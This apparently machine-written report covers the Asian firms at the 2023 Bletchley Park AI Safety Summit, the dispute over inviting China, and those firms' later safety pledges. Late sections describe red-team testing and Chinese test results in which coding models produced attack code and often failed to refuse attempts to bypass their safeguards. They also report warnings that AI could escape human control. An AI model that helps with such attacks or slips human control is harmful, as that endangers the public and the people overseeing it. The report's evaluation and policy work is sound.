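# Chinese and Other Asian Technology Companies at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

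## The official record: which Asian companies were there

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers from 28 countries took part, along with AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Five of the companies on the official attendee list were Asian: Alibaba and Tencent of China, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Sony of Japan. China's government also sent a delegation, over the objections of some British lawmakers.

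The summit was about "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The government was mainly concerned that someone might misuse such a model, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, and that people might lose control of an advanced system. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation mostly to other international bodies, though one session covered risks to society. One of the summit's five objectives directly concerned companies. It was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer.

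### How the two days worked

According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day opened with a plenary at which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke first, followed by representatives of leading AI nations. Delegates then split into eight roundtables, each meant to mix people from different fields. Four covered risks (misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society), and four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The day ended with a panel on AI in education. The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* noted, which is partly why so little is known about what any company said in them.

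On the second day, the summit split into two parallel tracks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' track, which was only for "like-minded" countries, the government's phrase for a smaller group of partners. Donelan chaired the other, for ministers from all 28 countries. Matt Clifford, one of the two representatives Sunak had appointed to prepare the summit, described this arrangement a week later in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. The leaders' track included the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore attending virtually, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023).

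Companies joined Sunak for a further session, and Clifford told the committee that the organisers drew up a separate invitation list of nine developers for it. Seven were American firms that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the other two were the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. None of the five Asian companies was on the list. Clifford described Donelan's track as "country-only", so the first day is the only part of the summit where the published arrangements clearly provided for them.

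### The attendee list

The main evidence that the five companies attended is the list of confirmed attendees on the UK government's guidance page, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Officials last updated the page on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The list has 120 entries: 27 governments (not counting Britain, the host), seven multilateral organisations, 46 bodies under academia and civil society, and 40 under "Industry and related organisations".

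The government had planned for about 100 participants. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT reported 140 at the ministerial meeting (*MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance*, 2023). Even 140 people would be little more than one for each entry on the list, so a typical company probably had a single seat.

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 20 organisations with headquarters in the United States among the 40 listed under the industry heading. The five Asian companies make up one in eight of the 40. They make up about 15 per cent of the 34 that UKTN classed as technology companies; the rest were trade bodies and similar organisations. UKTN divided the technology companies into 18 larger established firms and 16 start-ups or scale-ups. All five Asian companies are large established firms, and the list includes no younger Asian AI companies.

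Nor were the five all doing the same kind of work:

- Alibaba had brought out the first of its Qwen language models, a family that the PyTorch Foundation dates to 2023.
- Tencent had launched a large language model of its own, Hunyuan, in September.
- Naver, which runs South Korea's main search portal, had released HyperCLOVA X, a language model built around Korean, in August.
- Samsung was about to show a model called Gauss, which it unveiled on 8 November, a week after the summit opened.
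- Sony's best-known AI system was Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races cars in a video game and that features in the 2023 headlines on Sony's *News & Events* page.

Sony's Sophy is impressive, but in the summit's terms it is "narrow AI", a system for one specific task. Being listed under industry therefore did not mean that a company built frontier models. Clifford told the committee that the few companies able to train models at the largest scale were all in the United States, London or China. He named no Chinese firm, but taken literally, his description excludes Naver, Samsung and Sony.

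Officials finished the list before the summit began, so strictly it shows who had said they would come. Saqib Bhatti, then a minister in the technology department, said in a reply of 28 November 2023 that it listed the organisations that attended (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). But two months later, in UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), he called it a list of those "who confirmed their attendance prior to" the event.

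*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published on 7 November, after the summit, names all five companies among the main participants. This is some confirmation that they attended, but the ministry probably copied the British list, even though it had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley Park. Its list of governments places Saudi Arabia between Kenya and the Netherlands, which is alphabetical only under the British entry, "Kingdom of Saudi Arabia".

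The evidence is better for the two Chinese firms, Alibaba and Tencent. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, reported after the summit that representatives of both firms had attended. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, also attended.

### Who represented the companies

The British list names organisations but not individuals. The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported on the opening day that the government had not disclosed who was coming from each country. In January 2024 Andrew Western, a Labour MP, asked for the names of those who had attended for organisations and governments. Bhatti replied that a more detailed list would follow "in due course", and that the department had meanwhile been following procedures to comply with data protection law. No such list appears to have come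 out since. The names have to come from the companies and the press, which identify two people.

Samsung and Naver are both Korean. Ha Jung-woo, who headed Naver's AI research centre, wrote on Facebook on 29 October that he would attend for Naver at the British government's invitation. Samsung's representative was Cheun Kyung-whoon, also known as Paul Cheun, president of Samsung Research and chief technology officer of the division that makes the company's phones and consumer electronics. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain* reported, based on Ha's post, that Ha, Cheun and the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had received British invitations. Ha and Cheun held senior technical posts but were not chief executives, although Clifford had spoken in early October of filling the industry seats with chief executives, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will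 be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

Ha added that Britain had invited only three parties from South Korea: the government, Samsung Electronics and Naver, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Samsung to Attend UK AI Summit with Government Next Month*. Ha was an invited guest with some reason to be pleased that so few were invited, and may not have known of invitations that others declined. Still, the remark matches the official list exactly, which has South Korea under governments, Naver and Samsung under industry, and no Korean university or institute under academia.

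No reliable public source seems to name the people who represented Alibaba, Tencent or Sony. The Irish News mentioned "executives" from Sony without naming them. Concordia AI named Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister of science and technology, and its own chief executive, but nobody from Alibaba or Tencent. So it is not known whether the three companies sent senior managers, researchers or government-relations staff. Sony's attendance itself is known only from the British list and from reports that seem to derive from it.

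### Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese delegation

The British list places China under governments, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the state's main scientific research body) and Concordia AI under academia and civil society, and Alibaba and Tencent under industry. The list does not connect Alibaba or Tencent with the Chinese state, and Concordia AI also called both companies non-governmental.

Reuters described them differently. Chen and Goh (2023), in *China to send tech vice minister to global AI summit in Britain*, reported on 30 October that Wu would be "joined by" representatives of the Chinese foreign ministry and of companies and academic bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. This suggests a national delegation led by a vice minister. The report relied on one source, who declined to be named, and neither the companies nor the British Foreign Office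 immediately responded to requests for comment. A day or so later, Chinese state television confirmed that Wu would lead a delegation. When Reuters covered the broadcast, it repeated the claim about the companies but attributed it to its own earlier reporting, so the broadcast is not a second source for that claim.

The two descriptions can both be true, since a company may hold its own British invitation and still travel with, or sit near, a vice minister from its own country. Neither description establishes who picked Alibaba and Tencent. If British officials did, the two firms were there on the same footing as Naver, whose representative said the British government had invited him. If Beijing picked them, under the invitation that Chen and Goh say the Chinese government accepted in late October, they were closer to members of a state delegation, though Britain listed them under industry.

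One piece of evidence weakly suggests that London, rather than Beijing, proposed the Chinese participants. In October 2023 an MP asked whether Britain had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company. The minister Paul Scully did not answer directly, but wrote that the government had "actively considered national security" in choosing partners and invitees (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His reply suggests that British officials looked at participants one by one, but they could equally have been vetting names that Beijing had put forward.

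Wu's movements are clearer. He spoke at the opening plenary, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. He did not appear in public on the second day, so reporters supposed that Britain had shut China out. Reuters' *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023) reports that his ministry said he had been present. Clifford's evidence explains that China took part in Donelan's track, while Sunak's was for the like-minded countries. No account of the second day mentions anyone from Alibaba or Tencent.

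### Companies that were not on the list

Two companies are a small sample of Chinese AI at the time. Chen and Goh cited a count by the brokerage CLSA of at least 130 large language models in China, some 40 per cent of the world total. The British list does not include the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei, TikTok's owner ByteDance, or Baidu, the search company behind the chatbot Ernie Bot. Lack of interest in AI safety is unlikely to fully explain Huawei's absence, since the Concordia AI newsletter that covered the summit also described a new paper by Huawei researchers on aligning language models by having them analyse their own mistakes.

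The governments of India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore are on the list, but no companies from those countries are. The Asian organisations listed under academia and civil society are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the National University of Singapore and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. The institute had built the Falcon language models, so its work was closer to the summit's subject than Sony's was. Counting only the organisations listed under industry therefore leaves out at least one Asian developer of general-purpose AI.

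A company could be missing because it was not invited, because it declined, or because it had not confirmed by 31 October, so these gaps do not show whom Britain turned away. The invitation list would settle the matter, but the government has not published it. In November 2023, Bhatti answered a parliamentary question that asked for both the invitation and attendance lists, but he linked only to the attendance list.

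## The political argument over inviting China

Britain never published its full invitation list, but ministers confirmed that they had invited China, and politicians argued about that for months. The dispute was mainly within the governing Conservative Party, and it was about the Chinese state much more than about Alibaba or Tencent.

### From the first calls to Truss's letter

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, Downing Street said only that it would invite "like-minded" countries, which seemed to rule China out. Devlin (2023) reported on 8 June, in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, that some senior Conservatives wanted China there. Tobias Ellwood, chair of the Commons defence committee, thought Britain should "absolutely" invite it. He compared AI to nuclear power and wanted strict international rules that everyone signed up to from the start.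 Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted to learn more about China's AI capabilities and to seek common standards.

In July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* covered another call to include China. In August, the Labour MP Darren Jones, chair of the business and trade committee, wrote that China "ought to be" at the summit, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023). Jones conceded that tension between China and the United States would keep military AI off the agenda.

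Opposition grew louder in September after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier that year under the Official Secrets Act, on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing has sanctioned, opposed China's attendance in an interview about the case on 11 September, Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023). He also told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak", HuffPost UK reported.

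James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, nevertheless confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He had just become the first foreign secretary in five years to visit China. He argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Hughes (2023) writes in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that reporters asked Downing Street whether China now counted as like-minded. Sunak's spokesman did not answer yes or no. He called China an authoritarian country and a "significant challenge", and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. He added that each country would choose its own representative, so he was describing an invitation to a government.

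Much of the public argument took place on 26 October, less than a week before the summit. In the morning Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told BBC radio that China had accepted the invitation, but that ministers would "wait and see" who turned up (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Sunak then gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society and defended the invitation. Liz Truss, his immediate predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw it.

 

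Her letter emerged after the speech, according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Sunak had been answering earlier critics, though the press presented his words as a reply to hers.

### The objections and the replies

Truss's letter makes the fullest case against the invitation. Its premise is that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and has already used technology to oppress millions of people. Supporters of the invitation largely accepted this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called China's misuse of surveillance technology "horrific" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. But he argued that this was not a reason to keep China out, because exclusion would do nothing to slow Chinese AI development.

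A regime's abuse of a technology is a better reason to refuse to help it than to refuse to talk to it, so much depends on whether the summit would help China. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would not, because the talks were about safety and Britain would share technological advances only with allies. The Conservative MP Bob Seely, who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, was less sure. He thought China might "see what everyone is up to" and then go its own way, but he still called the invitation "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

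Seely had a point, because research on how someone could misuse a model also reveals what it can do. Emran Mian, a senior official, later said that the British AI taskforce had presented early findings at the roundtables (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The taskforce presumably chose findings it was willing to let China see. Ministers said little about how they had weighed the danger. When an MP asked what assessment they had made of the invitation's effect on national security, Scully replied that inviting China was in the national interest, but described no assessment (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2023).

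Truss also cited the 2020 decision by Dowden, then digital secretary, to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her view that this "should have informed decisions about invitations". The comparison was awkward for the government because Dowden had announced China's acceptance that morning. It is not a close comparison, though, because a guest at a two-day meeting, unlike a supplier of network equipment, has no lasting place in a country's infrastructure. Dependence on Chinese AI models would be more like the Huawei case, but Clifford told the committee that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member who thought the invitation sensible, answered that this could change.

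She then argued that "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. Sunak (2023) claimed in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying" to engage all the leading AI powers, an argument that did not require China to be trustworthy.

*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports a disagreement between two experts about how much engaging China could achieve. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite bad relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied that American diplomats had found even narrow cooperation with China difficult.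 The diplomats believed that China subordinates shared problems such as climate change and space debris to its rivalry with America. Trager's example shows that rivals can make a treaty, but Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. China's signature therefore committed it to little and meant less than it would have on a treaty.

Truss wanted Britain to work with allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", as quoted in Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered that AI "does not respect borders". If a dangerous model came from China, an agreement among Western governments would not protect people in Britain from it. Clifford wrote before the summit that the conversation had to include countries with which Britain had "profound differences", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global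 AI Safety Summit*.

This reply depends on China being important in frontier AI development. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that China and the United States were the two major players in developing some frontier models. But Ding also said that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's Ernie Bot even in Chinese. He expected heavy investment to narrow the gap, so the case for inviting China rested partly on the progress its companies were expected to make.

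The government did make a concession by reserving the leaders' session for like-minded countries. The security scholar Qin An objected to this in *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accusing those countries of forming a "small circle" that excluded China.

Duncan Smith's objection differed from Truss's. He thought that engagement itself made Britain look weak, and said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". The Global Times article lends his view some support because it presents the invitation as proof that the world cannot govern AI without China. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, instead expected China's presence to help Britain assert itself in AI governance.

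Chatham House took a middle position. It admitted that the invitation might seem to contradict Britain's description of China as an "epoch-defining" challenge, but it favoured including China, which had advanced AI and detailed rules for it, while treating the risks with caution and trying to win over doubters at home and abroad. It did not say what caution would involve.

### Did anyone object to the companies?

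No one seems to have published criticism of Alibaba or Tencent for attending. Truss objected to "representatives of the same Chinese state", and in the quoted parts of her letter she names only one company, Huawei, which was not on the attendee list.

The parliamentary question about BGI, the Chinese genomics firm, was the closest thing to a challenge over a company. A companion question, asked on 13 October, was about the Chinese state's activity in genomics and its effect on British security (Parallel Parliament). The concern was apparently genetics rather than language models.

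Timing partly explains the silence about the firms. Reuters named Alibaba and Tencent as participants on 30 October, four days after Truss's letter, and the official list dates from the following day. But the firms did not become an issue in the first exchanges after the summit either. When Donelan reported to the Commons on 9 November, she acknowledged that some MPs had "understandably questioned" the invitation to China. Labour's spokesman, Matt Rodda, did not mention China in his reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Bell's questions to Clifford on 8 November were about the Chinese government's part in the summit and Chinese technology in general.

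Chatham House noted that Britain had kept Huawei out of 5G because of the company's close association with the Chinese government, and critics could have asked how close Alibaba and Tencent were to it. Supporters also had reason to mention the two firms, since China counted as a leading AI power largely because of what its companies built. Global Times named both among the developers of China's large language models.

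When an MP named a Chinese university and a Chinese company after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a minister still responded by talking about the country. The minister declined to try to pronounce either name and said it was important "for China to be in the room" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit Debate* (2024)).

The invitations to Naver, Samsung and Sony seem to have caused no dispute. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* listed Samsung and Sony among the technology giants due to attend, and also described Downing Street defending its invitation to China. South Korea and Japan were among the like-minded countries, so Truss's objections did not apply to them. Nobody seems to have attacked Alibaba or Tencent by name either, so the difference lay in how British politicians saw the countries, and is little evidence of how they saw the companies.

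### Verdicts after the summit

Some people had said that Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never reach an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," Sunak (2023) said on 2 November in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration the day before had proved the second group wrong, but it was too early to judge Truss's prediction that China would break an agreement.

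Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak "appears to have ridden out the controversy". Gill noted that Elon Musk had called China's involvement "essential", and found it strange that a prime minister should seek a technology entrepreneur's approval for the decision. Martin thought the decision was correct because global AI rules would not deserve the name without Beijing's signature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise called the decision "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

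Drexel doubted that the summit had changed much between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. He told Henshall that anyone who thought it showed them coming together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees". The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China only two weeks earlier, and Drexel described American policy as close to economic war. He suggested that talking about safety might give China time to develop its own AI. He could also imagine China cooperating in earnest if its leaders decided that the chip restrictions had made it impossible to keep up. They might then push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

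## What the companies said, and what they pledged later

The five Asian companies said much less in public than the politicians who argued over China's invitation, and there seems to be no record of what the companies said inside the summit.

The official summaries of the eight roundtables, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), name each chair and list the main points discussed, but do not identify who made them. None of the chairs came from an AI company, so no remark can be attributed to Alibaba, Tencent, Naver, Samsung or Sony.

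The closest thing to a record of what the companies said is the summary of the roundtable on what developers should do, which Donelan chaired. According to the summary, developers have made significant progress on policies for scaling up their models responsibly, but better policies are needed within "months, not years". It describes company policies as a baseline that cannot replace government standards and regulation. Developers also have a special responsibility, according to the summary, to help with safety research and to share data on how people use their systems. The government did not publish who sat at which table, so perhaps none of the five companies took part.

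The roundtable on unpredictable advances warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. This matters to Alibaba, which publishes models for anyone to download. The scientists' roundtable wanted "geographical and linguistic inclusion", which sounds like something Naver would say, though many other participants could have said it too.

### Naver and Samsung

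Among the five companies' delegates, only Naver's Ha Jung-woo made comments on the summit that are easy to find, and he made them before it began. In Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver to attend AI Safety Summit in UK this week*, he said Naver had been working on "safe AI that considers Korean realities". He took the invitation as recognition of Naver's technology and ethics, and promised to speak out so that Korea could play "a leading role" in the global discussion. The Asia Business Daily reported that he wrote on Facebook that he would represent "the Republic of Korea and Naver", an unusual description for a company researcher to give himself, since the science minister was also going.

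It is not known whether Ha spoke out. In its report on the summit, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT named Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the business leaders, but did not mention Ha or Samsung's Cheun Kyung-whoon. The ministry also reported that its minister had talked about low-power AI chips, but did not suggest that the minister was speaking for Samsung, which makes chips.

Nine months after the summit, Naver (2024) wrote that it had taken part "to show our commitment to AI safety", and called its HyperCLOVA X a frontier model. It described technical failings such as invented facts, bias and hate speech as the "first and most immediate" kind of risk, although the summit had treated them as secondary. Misuse and loss of human control came next.

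Naver's testing followed the same priorities. Its red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, regularly tested HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas. The five that Naver named were hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement. Testing for these makes sense in a public product, but it would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

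Cheun does not seem to have said anything in public about the summit. Another Samsung executive, Kyung Kye-hyun, called for more research on the "safety, trustworthiness and sustainability" of AI on 7 November 2023, according to Daum News' *Samsung CEO highlights AI safety research* (2023). Kyung, who ran the chip business, was opening the Samsung AI Forum in Suwon, South Korea, which the company had held since 2017. He also used the speech to promote Samsung's memory chips. The speech shows that Samsung's leaders were thinking about safety that week, but it is not evidence of what Cheun said in Britain.

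### Sony, Alibaba and Tencent

Nobody at Sony seems to have commented publicly on the summit, in English or Japanese. Eight months before the summit, however, Sony's Hiroaki Kitano gave a keynote on "resilient and responsible AI" at an event described by the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives (2023). He argued that society needed AI that could help it respond to planetary and national crises, a view more about the purpose of AI than the dangers of frontier models.

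Sony Group also has an AI ethics office, which presented its work to Japan's Cabinet Office. The presentation described a trial in Rome that used Sony's image sensors to find empty parking spaces and make crossings safer for pedestrians. Systems like this raise questions about privacy and reliability, but they are not frontier AI.

No comment by Alibaba's or Tencent's representatives seems to have appeared in English or Chinese. China Daily's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) covered Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui's speech at the opening plenary, but he spoke for the Chinese government, and the companies may disagree with it about what rules they should operate under.

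### Who signed what

More is known about what the companies did next. The second summit, the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, produced voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In December 2024 a Chinese industry body launched its own pledges. The table shows which of the five companies signed each set.

| Company | On the Seoul participants list | Signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Signed the Chinese commitments |
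|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tencent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes |
| Sony | No | No | No |

The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes Tencent, which did not sign the commitments, but not Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company that did. Two Korean participants, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, also did not sign. Tencent's presence in Seoul and Alibaba's absence are therefore weak evidence of how either company viewed the commitments.

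The 16 original signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In these frameworks, the companies had to define when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how they would stay below that threshold. If a company could not stay below it, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

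This promise was more specific than any the five companies are known to have made at Bletchley Park. But each signatory would set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, so a company could keep the promise by setting them high.

It is not clear why Alibaba and Tencent did not sign the commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the people who drew them up had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but did not say which ones. It thought that Chinese companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. In February 2025 the British government added more signatories, including the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) described MiniMax as backed by Alibaba and Tencent, neither of which had signed.

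The Korean companies had a bigger role in Seoul than in Britain. Sunak had invited neither to his session with developers, but both addressed the leaders' session that South Korea co-hosted. The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* reported that Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, said by video that the world needed to discuss how to minimise the misuse of AI while maximising its benefits. He also talked about Samsung's energy-efficient chips and its education programmes for young people. In the reported parts of the speech, he did not say what Samsung would do if one of its own models proved dangerous.

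### Naver's case for many models

Naver's founder, Lee Haejin, said that a search engine offers many results and lets the user choose, whereas an AI system usually gives one answer. He argued that if a few systems dominate, people will learn about history and culture only from those systems' answers, and children will be especially affected. He concluded that the world needs many models that understand the culture of each region, and Naver described this diversity as a fundamental part of AI safety.

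The first steps are plausible, but the conclusion only partly follows. Having a Korean model as well as an American one gives the world more variety, but a Korean teenager who uses only the Korean model still gets one answer. Lee's argument works better if people compare several models, or if one model presents several points of view. Having more models also does little about misuse or loss of control, and more developers would mean more companies that have to keep dangerous capabilities in check.

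Naver also has a commercial interest here. Lee said the company would help other countries build "sovereign AI", AI that a country develops with its own infrastructure and data. In August 2025 Sung Nakho, an executive at Naver's cloud business, described a strategy to "build and export AI ecosystems tailored to each country" (The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Sung Nakho, Executive Vice President of Naver Cloud*). This interest helps explain why Naver presented cultural diversity as a matter of safety, though it does not make Lee wrong about culture.

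By the Paris summit, Naver was talking mainly about its products. According to Naver's account, its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, spoke there about AI for online comics and shopping. The account does not quote her on severe risks. A June 2026 headline on the company's website announces a partnership with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on a gigawatt-scale "AI factory".

### The safety frameworks

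Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit and well before the deadline. The framework was the first in South Korea and covers the risks of loss of control and misuse, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*.

Naver assesses its most capable systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, and again if a system's capability grows more than sixfold. The extra assessment is useful because a model can improve a great deal between scheduled checks, but when it happens depends heavily on how Naver measures capability, which The Asia Business Daily did not explain.

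To address misuse, Naver considers what a system is for and how much protection it needs. For example, it would offer a system for developing biochemical substances only to users with special qualifications. If a system needs strong safeguards, Naver will not deploy it until they are in place. This is close to the Seoul promise on deployment. The Seoul promise also covers development, but The Asia Business Daily did not mention a point at which Naver would stop developing a model.

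Samsung's response was narrower. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, included Naver among twelve companies with published policies. It mentioned Samsung separately because the company had published a framework for "on-device" AI, which runs on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. Such models have to be fairly small, so rules for them are unlikely to cover much of frontier AI. If Samsung had no frontier models, it had little to write a fuller framework about, and signing in Seoul had required little of it.

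*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, probably including Naver's, and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

### What Alibaba and Tencent promised

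Alibaba and Tencent were among the first 17 companies to sign the Chinese pledges, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. So were Baidu and Huawei, neither of which was on the Bletchley Park list. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives an English text with six commitments:

- Appoint a leader and teams responsible for AI safety, and set "realistic safety risk baselines".
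- Test models before releasing or updating them, including with red teams.
- Protect training data and users' data.
- Secure the hardware and software that AI systems run on.
- Tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
- Research the safety of newer applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul commitments. That is fair for the general approach, since both ask companies to assess risks, test models and be open about what they do. But the Chinese text has no equivalent promise to abandon a model whose risks are too high, and it sets no deadline for publishing a safety framework. For large models, it prioritises testing in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention biological weapons.

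Tencent has also published five principles. One is that AI should serve humanity. Another is that Tencent sets "safety red lines" to help it identify and deal with hazards quickly. Tencent does not say on the page what the red lines are, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has crossed one. The other principles cover risk management, telling users about AI's limits, and working with the industry on technical standards.

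Both companies gained some influence over Chinese AI standards at about the same time. In December 2024 China's industry ministry set up an AI standards committee whose members included executives from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei (Feng, in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*). This influence may matter more than the pledges in the long run, because official standards can be more precise than voluntary promises and harder to ignore.

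In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-affiliated think tank behind the Chinese commitments, released test results for 15 openly available coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, by then called Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards.

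These results are worrying. They show that some models from companies that had signed the pledges were still easy to misuse a year later. The newsletter does not break the results down by company, so the two high-risk models may not have been Alibaba's. The results also do not show that any company broke the commitments, which require testing but set no pass mark.

### Ha Jung-woo's move into government

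Ha, who had said in 2023 that he would represent his country as well as his employer, later became South Korea's first presidential secretary for AI. He ran unsuccessfully for parliament in 2026. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* reported that he took up a minister-level post at the end of August 2026 as standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy.

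At his first press conference in the post, on 31 August, Ha said that South Korea had to be able to make its own frontier models, mainly because other countries might cut off access to theirs. In June the United States had placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and Ha expected more such controls as models became better at hacking. In Choi and Ahn (2026), *Ha Jung-woo: We must make frontier AI ourselves*, he conceded that South Korea would not need its own models if foreign open models were good enough, but he thought that a gap in access to AI would become a gap in almost every industry.

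In 2023 Ha had talked about AI that suited Korean realities, and Naver's founder had argued for national models on cultural grounds. Ha now wanted national models for economic and strategic reasons, which are easier to justify to a finance ministry. He no longer spoke for Naver, though the policy could benefit companies like it.

Ha returned to the subject of safety on 1 October, at his council's seminar on whether to slow AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had warned in September that AI might outgrow human control. Korean industry representatives and experts replied that their country would fall further behind if it slowed down alone. Ha called "safe frontier AI" a necessity for South Korea, according to Seo (2026), *Securing safe frontier AI capability is a necessity, not a choice*. Another speaker, from the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South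 Korea to be able to assess and control dangerous models independently. This is a better safety argument for local expertise than the fear of falling behind, but a country might be able to build that expertise without training its own frontier model.

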